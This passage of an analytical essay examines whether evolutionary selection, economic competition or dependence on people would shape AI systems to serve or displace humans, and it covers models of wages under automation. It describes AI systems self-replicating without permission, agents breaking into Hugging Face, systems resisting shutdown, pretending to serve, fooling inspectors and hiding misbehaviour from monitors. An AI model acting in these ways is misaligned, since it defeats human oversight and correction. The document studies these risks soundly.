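Boudry and Friederich also follow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith in treating natural selection as a matter of degree. In the clearest cases, small random changes pass from parent to offspring and the environment determines which survive. AI development differs because engineers make large, deliberate changes and borrow ideas from one another. But borrowing can also help a bad trait spread. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares it to the way bacteria acquire antibiotic resistance by copying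 genes from quite different bacteria, without waiting for the right mutation. An AI system that could find and add useful code from elsewhere could acquire traits in the same way.

Boudry and Friederich admit that domestication doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army might select AI systems for being lethal. Breeders can also get results they didn't want. For most of history they knew nothing about genes, and potato breeders sometimes produced poisonous plants by reactivating a dormant gene. Both philosophers accept that AI developers, who understand little of what goes on inside their models, may be returning to this earlier kind of engineering, but they don't see why it should favour selfishness in particular.

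They also don't accept that competition must make products more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, legal settlements helped bankrupt the company. Airlines are a good counterexample to the claim that competition always erodes safety. But a plane crash is obvious, it kills the airline's own customers, and the airline gets the blame. An AI agent that quietly breaks rules for its owner can please the customer while harming somebody else, and the harm may take years to show. Buyers of AI agents therefore don't put the same pressure on companies as airline passengers do, even if both would say they care about safety.

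There is little evidence of what buyers reward. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry says that companies, regulators and consumers all push for obedient and helpful models, so strongly that the models can be irritatingly cautious and sycophantic. He also cites the writer Will Rinehart, who finds that newer models score better on alignment tests and credits competition for part of the improvement. The trend is encouraging, but we can't tell from the scores how much of the change came from customers, and a model can do well on a test without behaving well elsewhere. A better test would be to give similar customers two versions of a model that differ in one trait, record which version they keep paying for, and then check whether the developer builds on that one. Neither Boudry nor Hendrycks reports anything like this. Without such evidence, nobody knows whether a trait such as concealment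 gives a model a 10% advantage in the market, no advantage or a penalty.

Sycophancy is an awkward case for both sides. It supports the domestication reply, because flattery hardly looks like an attempt to dominate the user. But few customers would ask for a model that flatters them. Darwin distinguished breeders who select methodically from those who change a breed unconsciously by keeping the animals they like best, and sycophancy looks like a result of unconscious selection.

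Critics suggested that online platforms might select AI systems for their ability to hold people's attention. Boudry answered that the harm would come from human motives such as profit, not from blind evolution, as when tobacco companies design addictive cigarettes. He is right about the cause, but the argument that AI could replace people without anyone intending it has always allowed for such motives. So if his reply succeeds, the danger remains, with an economic cause rather than a biological one.

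### When breeders lose control

Both sides agree that blind selection among AI systems would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich say that if such systems reproduced on their own for many generations and competed for computing power and money, the survivors might well resist being switched off. The two sides disagree about how close we are to this kind of selection.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, published a paper on "evolvable AI" in April 2026. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from the surroundings without anyone choosing. Boudry describes one of their ecosystem examples, Tierra, a system in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites appeared in it, and then parasites of the parasites. Tierra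 is good evidence that selfish behaviour can evolve in software without anyone designing it, although its programs are tiny and never leave the computers set aside for them.

A harder case is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents rewrite their own code to produce new agents. Müller and colleagues regard it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry disagrees because the agents leave offspring mainly by doing well on programming tests that people chose. He seems to be right about who controls reproduction. But the system generates its own variants, which was one of the two jobs breeders used to do, so people are left only with choosing the test.

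People could also lose control of selection. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published its weights, so hobbyists, competitors and criminals can all select. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that thousands of separate farmers bred medieval crops, and that breeders with different tastes select for different traits. That makes it less likely that all AI systems will evolve towards a single selfish type. Having many breeders is less reassuring about the worst type, because a strain that spreads well needs only a few careless or malicious ones to get started.

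The critics' other objection is that people breed cows for milk and corn for size, but breed AI systems for intelligence, the advantage that lets people control other species. Boudry replies that chess computers have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so getting better at chess gives it no new way to affect its owner, whereas an agent that can write software and use the internet gains new ways as it improves. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did so without their developer's authorisation and without thousands of generations of blind selection.

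Testing is another weak point. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that breeders of complex AI systems will have to judge them by outward behaviour, which makes rare disasters easy to miss. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in a million tasks. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then give it ten million tasks a day, it will do something disastrous about ten times a day. Boudry replies that dog breeders, too, judged animals by their behaviour without understanding their genes. But a developer's mistake may reach millions of customers at once, rather than being limited to one dog.

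Trying to remove bad variants can leave survivors that are harder to remove, just as antibiotics have bred resistant bacteria. In the earlier example, suppose people delete 10% of B's copies each cycle, which is enough to make its share shrink slowly. Then a new strain of B appears that people detect only half as often, so they delete 5% of its copies. Deletion now favours this strain over the original, and the ratio of its copies to A's grows by a factor of 1.1 × 0.95, or 1.045, each cycle, doubling about every sixteen cycles.

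Boudry accepts this argument and expects some AI systems to escape and reproduce at some point, but he doubts that they would end the world. Computer viruses and the people who fight them have been in an arms race for decades without a catastrophe, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He acknowledges one exception, that humans wiped out many large animals in the late Pleistocene, but thinks feral AI systems would be in a weaker position because they would face domesticated ones working for people. That defence requires the domesticated systems to be at least roughly as capable as the feral ones and to stay loyal. The comparison with parasites also has a problem, because a parasite that kills all its hosts has nowhere to live, while an AI system might not need a host.

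The two sides are close on policy. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute that publicised the "evolvable AI" paper, summarises the paper's main recommendation as absolute and complete central control over the reproduction of AI systems. Such control would be hard to reconcile with publishing model weights. Boudry supports the narrower step of banning the release of self-replicating agents. Müller and colleagues consider the matter urgent, partly because of experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without permission.

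Neither camp says how a regulator would recognise when people have stopped acting as breeders. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for measurable limits, and want assessors to examine both the model and the whole system of agents around it. The arithmetic above suggests measuring whether people approve most new copies, and whether they can find and delete unwanted ones faster than those copies spread. People are still breeders if they can do either. If they can do neither, it isn't much use to call the systems domesticated.

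People could also lose control without blind selection taking over, since AI systems might choose and train their own successors. Boudry and Friederich think highly intelligent systems would do this with foresight, and would be no more willing than people to leave their future to chance. They therefore expect natural selection to fade away. This is a fair point against Hendrycks, but it offers little comfort to anyone worried about losing influence, because humans would no longer be choosing which systems come next.

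### Merging with people instead of replacing them

So far this section has treated AI systems and people as separate populations. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) consider whether the two might merge into one, so that selection would act on the pair as a unit. Something similar happened when two ancient microbes merged to form the complex cells that make up animals and plants. One of the microbes became the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy and can no longer live outside it.

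The idea requires the partners to reproduce together. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, suggests that children, who inherit their parents' genes, could also receive copies of the algorithms on their parents' devices. If some combinations of person and AI then left more descendants than others, selection would favour them. At present, though, people switch assistants whenever they like, and a company can update all its customers' assistants overnight. A child is also more likely to use the assistant her friends use than to inherit her mother's. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* therefore describes the merger as speculative.

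If AI assistants were passed from parents to children, selection would give people some protection against displacement of population, because an assistant that kept its owner from having children would have no child's device to move on to. Selection would offer much less protection against displacement of agency, because a family might do very well with its AI making all the decisions. Even the first kind of protection would last only as long as AI systems needed human families to spread. Lo and Zhao model what happens to AI's usefulness to people when that sort of need declines.

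## Does AI's dependence on people protect them?

Butler expected machines to be kind to the people they depended on. But a creature can need people without doing anything for them, as head lice do. In an unreviewed draft dated 18 November 2026, Lo and Zhao use a mathematical model to work out when AI systems that need people would also serve them, and what could make them stop.

In the model, an aligned copy of an AI system gives up some growth to serve people, for instance in public health, while a self-directed copy uses all its resources to make more copies. The aligned copy may still have no concern for people.

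AI's dependence on people doesn't by itself favour alignment, because a system that helps people in general also helps its competitors. Suppose one company's AI systems keep a city's power supply running. Reliable electricity lets engineers repair those systems faster, but it also lets them repair a rival's systems just as fast. The rival's systems get this benefit without doing that work, so they would gradually outcompete the helpful ones. Alignment can last only if people favour systems that help them over systems that don't.

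### Insurance against a shared failure

In the model, when a failure such as a faulty update or a power cut stops every copy in a lineage, people decide which copies to restart.

Suppose that serving people reduces a copy's growth by 10% and that a shared failure happens once in fifty cycles, where a cycle is one round of training and deployment. After a failure, people restart every copy that served them and no others, and the copies can't restart themselves. The table compares lineages by the share of copies that serve people. Sizes are relative to a lineage that never served people and never had a failure.

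| Share of copies that serve people | Size after 49 normal cycles | Size after one shared failure as well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.061 |
| 20% | 0.37 | 0.074 |
| 50% | 0.08 | 0.040 |
| All | 0.006 | 0.006 |

The lineage with 20% aligned copies ends up about thirteen times as large as the fully aligned one, while the fully self-directed one dies out. The self-directed lineage had the highest average growth per cycle of the five, but growth multiplies from one cycle to the next, so a single cycle with a growth factor of zero wipes it out. Serving people helps protect a lineage from extinction here, so selection can favour it even though it slows growth in ordinary times.

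### The formula

Let p be the chance of a shared failure in any cycle, and let c be the fraction of its growth that a copy gives up by serving people. People restore an aligned copy with probability s and a self-directed copy with probability 1 − s. The difference between those probabilities is r = 2s − 1, which is 1 if people never make a mistake and 0 if they do no better than chance.

For each copy that people restore, their help adds h_H copies to the next cycle. The lineage's own ability to recover adds h_A copies per copy, whether or not people help. In a normal cycle, each self-directed copy finances m copies in the next one.

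If a share f of the copies is aligned, a normal cycle multiplies the lineage by m(1 − cf), and a failure multiplies it by (1 − s)h_H + h_A + f r h_H. Because growth multiplies, the lineage that does best in the long run has the highest average logarithm of growth:

growth rate = p log[(1 − s)h_H + h_A + f r h_H] + (1 − p) log[m(1 − cf)]

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives the aligned share that selection favours:

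f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

The formula applies when s is above one half. A result below 0 means no alignment, and a result above 1 means full alignment.

The term p/c is the value of the insurance, which is higher when failures are common and service takes few resources. The next term subtracts for people's mistakes, since a self-directed copy that people restore by accident gets the insurance without providing the service. The last term subtracts for self-repair, because a lineage that can recover by itself needs human help less.

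With p = 0.02, c = 0.10 and perfect accuracy, selection favours an aligned share of 0.20 if the lineage can't repair itself at all. If its repair capacity is a tenth of people's (h_A/h_H = 0.1), the share falls to about 0.10. The share reaches zero at a ratio of about 0.204, so in this example the protection disappears once AI systems have about a fifth of people's ability to repair them.

The accuracy of people's judgments matters just as much. If people judge correctly 90% of the time and the lineage can't repair itself, the share is about 0.08. Below about 85.5% accuracy, the share is zero, even though the AI systems still depend completely on people.

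The formula also implies that more reliable AI systems would be less helpful. If engineers halved the rate of shared failures to 0.01, the best possible share would fall from 0.20 to 0.10, because the insurance would be worth half as much.

People can do much better by also rewarding good service in normal times. If B is the reward as a fraction of a copy's normal growth, selection favours full alignment whenever r × B is at least c. With perfect accuracy, a 10% reward would cover the 10% cost. With 90% accuracy, the reward would have to be 12.5%. Much of today's market may work this way, since customers pay for AI systems because they are useful. But customers reward what is good for them, which may not be good for anyone else.

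### How much alignment people need

Selection might favour some alignment, but less than people need. To find out how much they need, Lo and Zhao add an equation for the human population:

human growth rate = g + E × [f b − (1 − f)d]

Here g is the rate at which the human population would grow without AI, and E is people's exposure to AI, which rises with the number of AI copies per person. For each unit of exposure, aligned activity adds b to the population's growth rate and self-directed activity subtracts d.

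If help and harm weigh equally, b = d and the bracket becomes b(2f − 1), which is negative whenever f is below 0.5, as it is at a share of 0.20 or 0.10. If exposure can then rise without limit, the harm eventually outweighs g, however large g is, and the population shrinks towards zero. The AI systems may still be doing some good by then, and selection may still favour it.

This conclusion also requires that AI can outgrow people without human help. Suppose h_H = 1, h_A = 0.1 and m = 1.1, so that each self-directed copy finances 1.1 copies in a normal cycle. Without human help, a fully self-directed lineage would grow at a rate of 0.02 × log 0.1 + 0.98 × log 1.1, or nearly 5% per cycle. If a cycle takes six months, a human generation of 25 years contains fifty cycles, so AI would easily outgrow people.

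A limit on exposure, E, can keep the population from shrinking. With g = 0.03, b = d = 0.1 and an aligned share of 0.20, the population starts to shrink once E passes 0.5. If E can never exceed 0.4, perhaps because AI activity stays out of some parts of life, the population keeps growing, because any aligned share above 0.125 is then enough. Keeping some food production or medicine free of AI could therefore protect people in this model even if AI systems behaved no better.

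### When AI depends on people completely

Butler was partly right about machines that can't repair themselves at all. If AI has no capacity to repair itself (h_A is zero), and people's capacity for repair shrinks as their number does, AI cannot drive the human population to zero. As people decline, each shared failure destroys more of the AI population. With fewer AI systems, exposure falls and people recover. The proof assumes that exposure has an upper limit.

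AI systems don't have to be kind for people to survive. In one simulation, people were right only 80% of the time and the aligned share stayed at 0.20, below the 0.32 people needed. The human population fell until failures wrecked the AI population, then recovered, and the AI population grew again. People survived repeated declines, but the result doesn't establish a limit on how far their population could fall each time.

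A real population could die out at the bottom of such a decline. The model treats population as a continuous quantity, so even half a person can eventually grow back into millions. In reality, a few hundred survivors in one valley, for example, could all die in a single bad winter. Survivors of a collapse may also no longer know how to repair a data centre. Losing that knowledge would help them against the AI systems, but they could still starve.

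### How dependence can end

AI systems could escape their dependence by getting better at repairing themselves. In the example, a lineage that spends 1% of its growth on service has 10% of its copies serving people, and so gets 10 copies in every 100 back after a failure. If the same 1% spent on backup equipment would save more than 10 copies, selection favours the equipment. When Lo and Zhao included both options, they found that as the equipment improves past this break-even point, selection switches abruptly from favouring service alone to favouring no service at all.

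Growth in the number of AI systems can have the same effect even if the technology doesn't improve. If people can restore only a fixed amount of computing after each failure, doubling the number of AI copies halves the help each copy can expect. In the example with h_A/h_H = 0.1, doubling raises the ratio to 0.2 and cuts the aligned share from about 0.10 to 0.004, and a little more growth ends alignment. If AI can't keep growing without human help, shared failures sometimes bring the number of copies back down, and alignment may return.

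Whether each AI gets less human help as AIs multiply depends on the kind of repair. Ten technicians can replace only so many burnt-out machines a day, but one software patch can restore a million copies as easily as a thousand. Lo and Zhao assume the first kind of repair to study this dilution of help, and the second to study how the human and AI populations grow together.

In the second case, human numbers and AI alignment can reinforce each other. More people can do more repairs, which makes alignment more valuable to an AI lineage, and more alignment helps the human population grow. A decline in either can likewise lead to a decline in the other. Lo and Zhao simulated one such setting, in which AI's own repair capacity was 0.5 and people needed an aligned share of 0.32. In 52% of 1,000 runs, the share passed that level within ten human generations, after which people were safe.

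The runs differed only in when failures happened. Lo and Zhao show a run that people won, with five shared failures in the first human generation, and a run that people lost, with only one. Early failures held back the AI population while the human population was still building its capacity for repair. The 52% applies only to that setting and is not an estimate of humanity's chances.

### Who pays for the checking?

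People also have to keep checking which AI systems are helpful, and this takes time and money. If everyone benefits equally from better-behaved AI, each person is better off letting somebody else check. Lo and Zhao model this with two hereditary types of people, those who check AI systems and those who restore them indiscriminately. When the benefits are fully shared, the checkers have fewer descendants and gradually disappear, as does alignment.

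If checkers keep some of the benefit for themselves, the outcome depends on how many there are. When there are too few to make AI systems any more aligned, checking brings no private benefit and people stop doing it. If there are enough, checking is worth the effort and everyone starts doing it.

The model's use of heredity is unrealistic, because people don't inherit a habit of auditing software and can quickly change their minds, but free-riding doesn't depend on heredity. A hospital that pays to test a diagnostic system makes its supplier more careful, which also benefits other hospitals that paid nothing. Governments usually solve such problems by taxing everyone and hiring inspectors, as they do for restaurants and aircraft. The model has no government that could do this.

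### Alignment by control

For now, people have a more direct power, since they can refuse to run a system they don't like. Lo and Zhao represent this as a penalty that reduces the number of copies a self-directed system leaves. If inspectors never made mistakes and nobody could fool them, any penalty larger than the cost of service would let aligned systems outcompete self-directed ones.

Harsh penalties are counterproductive when inspectors make mistakes. Suppose inspectors misjudge 10% of systems, and that serving people reduces a system's growth by 10%, pretending to serve them by 15%, and escaping to computers outside human control by 20%. Systems that really serve people then grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. At a penalty of 90%, honest systems keep about 82% of their growth, because inspectors punish some of them by mistake, while pretenders keep 85%. Lo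 and Zhao cite a similar result from a 2025 training experiment by Baker and colleagues. When developers strongly penalised misbehaviour visible in models' written reasoning, the models kept misbehaving and hid it.

Even successful control may not have a lasting effect. Suppose control ends, people go back to restoring systems indiscriminately, and serving people reduces fully aligned systems' growth by 5%. If failures are rare, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed systems falls by about 5% every cycle. After fifty cycles, it is about 7.7% of what it was (0.95⁵⁰).

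People might not notice the aligned share falling for a long time. If there were 999 aligned copies for every self-directed one when controls ended, aligned copies would still make up nearly 99% after one human generation (fifty cycles), about 86% after two and 31% after three. In simulations where people kept favouring aligned systems to some extent, the average aligned share was still at least 87% after one generation, although it was heading for 48%, 38% or 20%. Good behaviour soon after controls end would therefore be weak evidence of good behaviour in the long run.

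People could also lose the ability to control AI. In a separate calculation, Lo and Zhao suppose that staying able to manage without AI reduces people's growth by 30%, but that only those who can manage without it leave descendants when AI fails badly. The share of people who stay independent is then the chance of such a failure in a generation divided by 0.3. That share is a third if the chance is 10%, and about 3% if the chance is 1%. If the power to penalise AI systems depends on independent people, reliable AI gradually weakens that power.

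### How much the results depend on the assumptions

The forecast of human decline depends on the assumption that self-directed AI harms people. Lo and Zhao assume rather than derive a positive value for d, which represents this harm. If d were zero, self-directed systems would be useless to people but harmless, and the human population would keep growing even with no alignment. AI systems could plausibly harm people by, for example, using land or electricity that people need, but the size of d would depend on how much they used and whether people could get more.

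The equation for human growth also leaves out how AI would change the number of births and deaths. It has no terms for wages, food prices, hospitals or decisions about having children. A richer society might have fewer children without being in any danger, yet this would count as harm in the equation. The equation is therefore better for showing how feedback between two populations could work than for predicting either population.

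The main model also assumes that copies in a lineage act independently, so 20% of a lineage's copies can serve people. But copies with the same weights often behave alike. Lo and Zhao consider the opposite extreme, in which all copies in a lineage do the same thing in each cycle. Selection then favours either full alignment or none. With p = 0.02, c = 0.10 and perfect accuracy, it favours full alignment if the lineage's own repair capacity is below about 0.6% of people's, and complete self-direction if it is above that. People would get far more help from a wholly dependent lineage than in the main model, but would lose all of it much sooner.

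The model also assumes that the people who restore AI systems are the same people the systems affect. In practice, a company's engineers will restart a failed system if it makes the company money, even if it harms the neighbours. In that case s would be low even though nobody had misjudged anything. Better tests wouldn't solve this, but liability might, since it would make the company pay for the harm its systems do to others.

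The model leaves out collective political decisions, so people in it can't pass a law, sign a treaty or agree to stop building AI systems when the human population starts to fall. This makes the results more pessimistic than they would be with governments that worked well. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions and collective decisions could change the conditions for coexistence, but they also point out that more capable AI systems might influence the institutions that are supposed to control them.

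Nobody has measured the parameters, including p, which is how often shared failures destroy every AI copy that people don't restore. Today a developer can usually reload a model's weights from a backup, so p may be tiny. To see how much the values matter, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations from ranges they considered illustrative, with AI wholly dependent on people and no rewards in normal times. Selection favoured as much alignment as people need in only 2.4% of them. With a 20% reward the figure rose to 36.4%, and with more favourable ranges for four of the parameters it was 99.7%. The answer therefore depends largely on the choice of ranges, but the exercise does show that rewarding good service all the time would help much more than relying on rescue after failures.

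Lo and Zhao say they used ChatGPT and Claude to check and extend the model and to supply several derivations, and they take responsibility for the final text. Anyone who knows calculus can check the formula for the aligned share by hand, but the longer proofs about the joint future of two populations need a careful referee.

### A model with government in it

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, gives governance a larger role. He starts from mutualism, a relationship in which two species benefit each other. In his model, AI provides memory, prediction and physical help, while people provide data, energy, maintenance and legal permission. Governance restrains both conflict and the growth of AI. He writes the change in the whole system as

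dx/dt = b − Ax − νx³

where x lists the condition of every person and AI system, b is outside support, A combines all the restraints minus the boost from cooperation, and the cubed term stops runaway growth. If the restraints are stronger than the boost in every direction, the system settles at the same point wherever it starts. More governance makes this condition easier to meet.

A society could settle into a stable state that leaves people miserable. The theorem also doesn't cover Chakraborty's own simulations, in which the outcome depends on the starting point. He ran them from a 35 × 35 grid of starting levels of AI development and governance. The system reached coexistence from 52.5% of these starting points, AI came to dominate from 40.5%, and the system got stuck in a state with little benefit to anyone from 7.0%. The outcome depended mostly on the starting level of AI development.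 The percentages depend on the range of starting levels in the grid, and the closeness of 52.5% to Lo and Zhao's 52% is a coincidence.

Chakraborty's comparison of policies is more informative. On an index where 1 is the best possible coexistence, moderate governance scored 0.991, no governance 0.320 and excessive governance 0.352. AI dominated only when there was no governance. Excessive governance prevented domination but suppressed so much useful AI that people and AI both did poorly. Chakraborty describes the simulations as tests of the model's internal consistency rather than measurements of a real society, and his equations assume that governance reduces conflict.

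The two models are useful for different questions. Chakraborty assumes that people and AI systems help each other and studies whether the relationship is stable. Lo and Zhao allow unhelpful competitors into the population and study whether the helpful ones survive. A relationship that is stable without such competitors could still fail once they enter. Similarly, a village pasture can feed everyone's sheep indefinitely if each family keeps ten, but that doesn't prevent one family from buying a hundred.

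### Competition for the same resources

Ecologists have simpler equations for two species that compete. Let H be the number of people and A the number of AI copies:

dH/dt = g_H × H × [1 − (H + αA)/K_H]

dA/dt = g_A × A × [1 − (A + βH)/K_A]

K_H is the number of people the world could support without AI, and K_A is the number of AI copies it could support without people. One AI copy uses up as much of what people need as α people would, and β measures one person's effect on AI in the same way. The growth rates g_H and g_A affect how fast the two populations change.

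*Coevolution Based Adaptive Monte Carlo Localization (CEAMCL)*, a robotics paper that uses these equations, lists four possible outcomes. Both populations survive if K_H is greater than αK_A and K_A is greater than βK_H. If only one inequality holds, the population on its left-hand side drives the other to extinction. If neither holds, either population can drive the other to extinction if it has a large enough head start.

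Suppose the world could support 10 billion people or 50 billion AI copies, with α = 0.1 and β = 1. Both populations survive, but the number of people settles at about 5.6 billion. If technology raises K_A, the number of copies the world could support, to 100 billion, αK_A reaches 10 billion and the human population falls to zero. The copies use up what people would have lived on, without attacking anyone. This is one way to explain the harm that Lo and Zhao assume.

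In ecology, the principle of competitive exclusion covers the extreme case in which two species live on exactly the same limited resource. *Leslie Population Models in Predator-prey and Competitive populations* (2024) describes their coexistence as unlikely but possible. The species that can get by on less of the resource usually wins. People and AI systems don't fit this case well, because people can't live on electricity and AI systems don't need food. They compete indirectly, for example when a data centre and a farm need the same land or water. People can also build more power stations, so the carrying capacities K_H and K_A aren't fixed as they might be for two kinds of yeast in a jar.

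These equations leave out AI's dependence on people, but it is easy to add. Suppose AI copies can run only while people maintain them, and each person can maintain 100, so that K_A is 100 times H. With the other values as before, the two populations settle at about 0.9 billion people and 91 billion AI copies. If each person could maintain 1,000 copies, there would be about 100 million people. The human population never reaches zero, which agrees with Lo and Zhao's result for wholly dependent AI even though the equations are quite different. But it settles about 90% below what the world could have supported in the first case, and about 99% below in the second.

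In this version, a low α protects the rest. People have some control over α because they decide how much land, water and electricity data centres may use. If they reserved enough of each for themselves, α would be close to zero, and nearly 10 billion people could live alongside any number of AI copies.

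## Could competition between firms leave people unable to earn a living?

Most adults live by selling their labour. AI could therefore threaten their food and housing by doing their work for less money, even if it took no land or water.

### A ceiling on wages

If an AI system does a job as well as a person, a firm has no reason to pay the person more than the AI system costs. Suppose AI can do an hour of a person's work for $1. Someone who works a ten-hour day at that job can then earn at most $10. If the cost drops to $0.20, they can earn at most $2 a day, which is below the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day.

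The wage ceiling depends on the price firms pay for AI, which may be far above the cost of the electricity it uses. If chips were so scarce that firms bid $50 for a human-equivalent hour, the ceiling would be $500 a day. What the wage can buy also matters. If AI halved the cost of living, $2 would buy what $4 buys now, and the worker would be above the poverty line. Wages would fall below subsistence, the amount a person needs to stay alive, only if AI got cheaper much faster than food and housing.

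The ceiling doesn't apply to work that customers want a person to do. Patients may insist on a human nurse, for example. But if software put millions of office workers out of a job, many of them would train as nurses, and nurses' pay could fall even though no machine had replaced a nurse.

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) acknowledges that average wages have risen through two centuries of automation, without lasting mass unemployment. He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do every kind of work that people do, might break this pattern. Weavers who lost their jobs to power looms could look for work that the looms couldn't do, but AGI would leave no work that only people could do.

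### Comparative advantage and the horse

Economists often reply with the principle of comparative advantage, which goes back to David Ricardo in the early nineteenth century. Under this principle, two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

Suppose a computer can produce either 100 designs or 20 letters in an hour, and a person can produce either one design or two letters. The computer is faster at both, but in the time it takes to write a letter it could produce five designs, while a person could produce only half a design in the time they take to write one. The owner should therefore buy letters from people and use the computer for designs. The two letters a person writes in an hour save a tenth of an hour of computer time. If the computer rents for $200 an hour, the owner can pay the person up to $20 an hour. If it rents for $2, the most the owner will pay is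 $0.20 an hour, which is again $2 for a ten-hour day.

*AGI will not make labor worthless* makes this argument by pointing out that a highly skilled worker on an assembly line can't teach at a university at the same time, so less skilled people still find work. A reader objects that if robots cost a twentieth as much as people, any company that doesn't switch will go bankrupt, and robots will take all the jobs. The objection is stronger about pay than about jobs, because a person who accepted a twentieth of the old wage would cost the same as the robot. But few people could live on that, and a minimum wage would make it illegal. Employers also have to train people, supervise them and give them workspace, and they won't hire anyone if this costs more than $0.20 an hour.

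Comparative advantage gives people something worth selling, but they may not earn enough from it to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that no law of economics guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level. It also notes that people still keep horses, mostly for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car.

Competition between firms can leave people unable to earn a living in the same way that tractors displaced plough horses. Once a tractor could plough a field for less than it cost to feed and stable a horse, farmers stopped keeping plough horses. Comparative advantage still applied, because a horse could have saved some tractor time, but that time was worth less than the horse's hay.

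People are more versatile than horses, which mainly pulled and carried things. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith argues that new tasks for people seem to have appeared faster than machines have taken over the old ones. Nothing like that happened for horses. How much this versatility protects people's ability to earn a living depends on how many tasks AI can't do and how quickly that number shrinks.

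### How far would wages fall?

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all work into tiny tasks of varying complexity. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, which rises steadily. People and machines are equally good at the automated tasks, and only people can do the rest. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of one kind holds back the others.

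In this model, automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, and lowers them by crowding workers into fewer tasks. If the amount of capital stays fixed, the crowding eventually outweighs the productivity gain. In one example with ten units of capital per worker, wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before machines can do 91%. People would still be needed for nearly a tenth of all tasks, but the entire workforce would be competing to do them, so labour would no longer be scarce.

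Investment pushes wages back up, because more machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Whether wages rise or fall therefore depends on how fast investment grows relative to automation. Korinek and Suh give a formula for the case where some tasks always remain for people. With the parameter values from their simulations, it gives these long-run results.

| Share of remaining human-only tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth per year |
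|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| 20% | None, after a fall to a fixed floor |

In Korinek and Suh's model, faster automation is good for workers up to a point. If its pace exceeds 18% a year, investment can't keep up and wages collapse. If machines eventually learn to do everything, wages collapse however much people invest. When Korinek and Suh assume that this takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another simulation, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of harder tasks not yet automated. Wages collapse, and people who depend on them have to wait until around the ninth year for them to start rising again.

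In the simulations, "collapse" means that the wage falls from about 1.40 to 0.50 in the model's units, not that workers starve. A worker on $200 a day would end up with about $71 a day, and would stay there while the economy grew by 18% a year. If a resource such as minerals is in fixed supply, the wage ends at 0.14, or about $20 a day for the same worker. That is still well above $3 a day, but a worker who starts on $20 a day would end up with $2.

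Society could also decide to keep some jobs for people, such as priest and judge. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these "nostalgic" jobs could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can do any work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while live performance probably isn't. Leaving a bottleneck entirely to people would hold back growth, because the number of people is limited, so AI eventually takes part in all of it. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only if their wages are too low to make automating it worthwhile. In either case,

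wage ≤ price of a unit of computing × units of computing needed to do the same work

In the long run this ceiling stops rising while the economy goes on growing, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

The ceiling could be quite high for a while. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the world's AI computing capacity at about 10²². If replacing a worker took as much computing as a brain does, that capacity could replace between 10,000 and a million people. Many jobs may need far less computing, and the supply of chips is growing, so nobody knows how long this scarcity would last. The same note argues that seeing, moving and handling objects may require so much computing that people keep physical jobs for a very long time, in which case labour would keep a positive share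 of income.

Restrepo also proves that total wages would be no lower after AGI than before it. If total wages fell, a group of workers could set up a zone without AGI, produce what they did before and be better off. Competition for workers would then raise wages outside the zone until nobody gained by leaving. The proof covers only workers as a group, so some, such as translators, could still lose badly while others gained. It assumes that human skill and computing power are the only scarce resources.

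This seems to contradict Korinek and Suh, but their workers need machines as well as skills to go back to the old methods, while Restrepo's need only their skills. In Korinek and Suh's model, renting a machine costs about three times as much after wages collapse, because AI has made machines so productive. Workers who went back to the old methods would have to pay that higher rent, and would earn no more than if they stayed. This model is closer to real life, since a farmer without land or a tractor can't simply go back to living as they did in 2020.

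The outlook for workers is better in models where automation is less complete. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that in all twelve industrialised countries they examine, labour's share of income is above the level that would maximise wages. If so, further automation should raise wages while reducing labour's share. They attribute 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019 to the fall in labour's share. No technology in that period could do almost any job, so it provides little evidence about AGI.

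*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) helps to show when AI could lower wages. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can swap AI for workers. If the elasticity is above 1, more AI reduces labour's share of income, but wages still rise unless the elasticity is above about 3. AI that could replace workers perfectly would have an infinite elasticity, so it could lower wages.

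### Living without wages

A wage of $2 a day needn't make people poor if they get enough money from other sources. Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people own companies, land and pension funds, and they can vote for governments that pay them an income.

Three hypothetical households each have two adults who together earn $60,000 a year and get a 5% return on any savings. Each adult's wage then falls to $2 a day for 300 working days.

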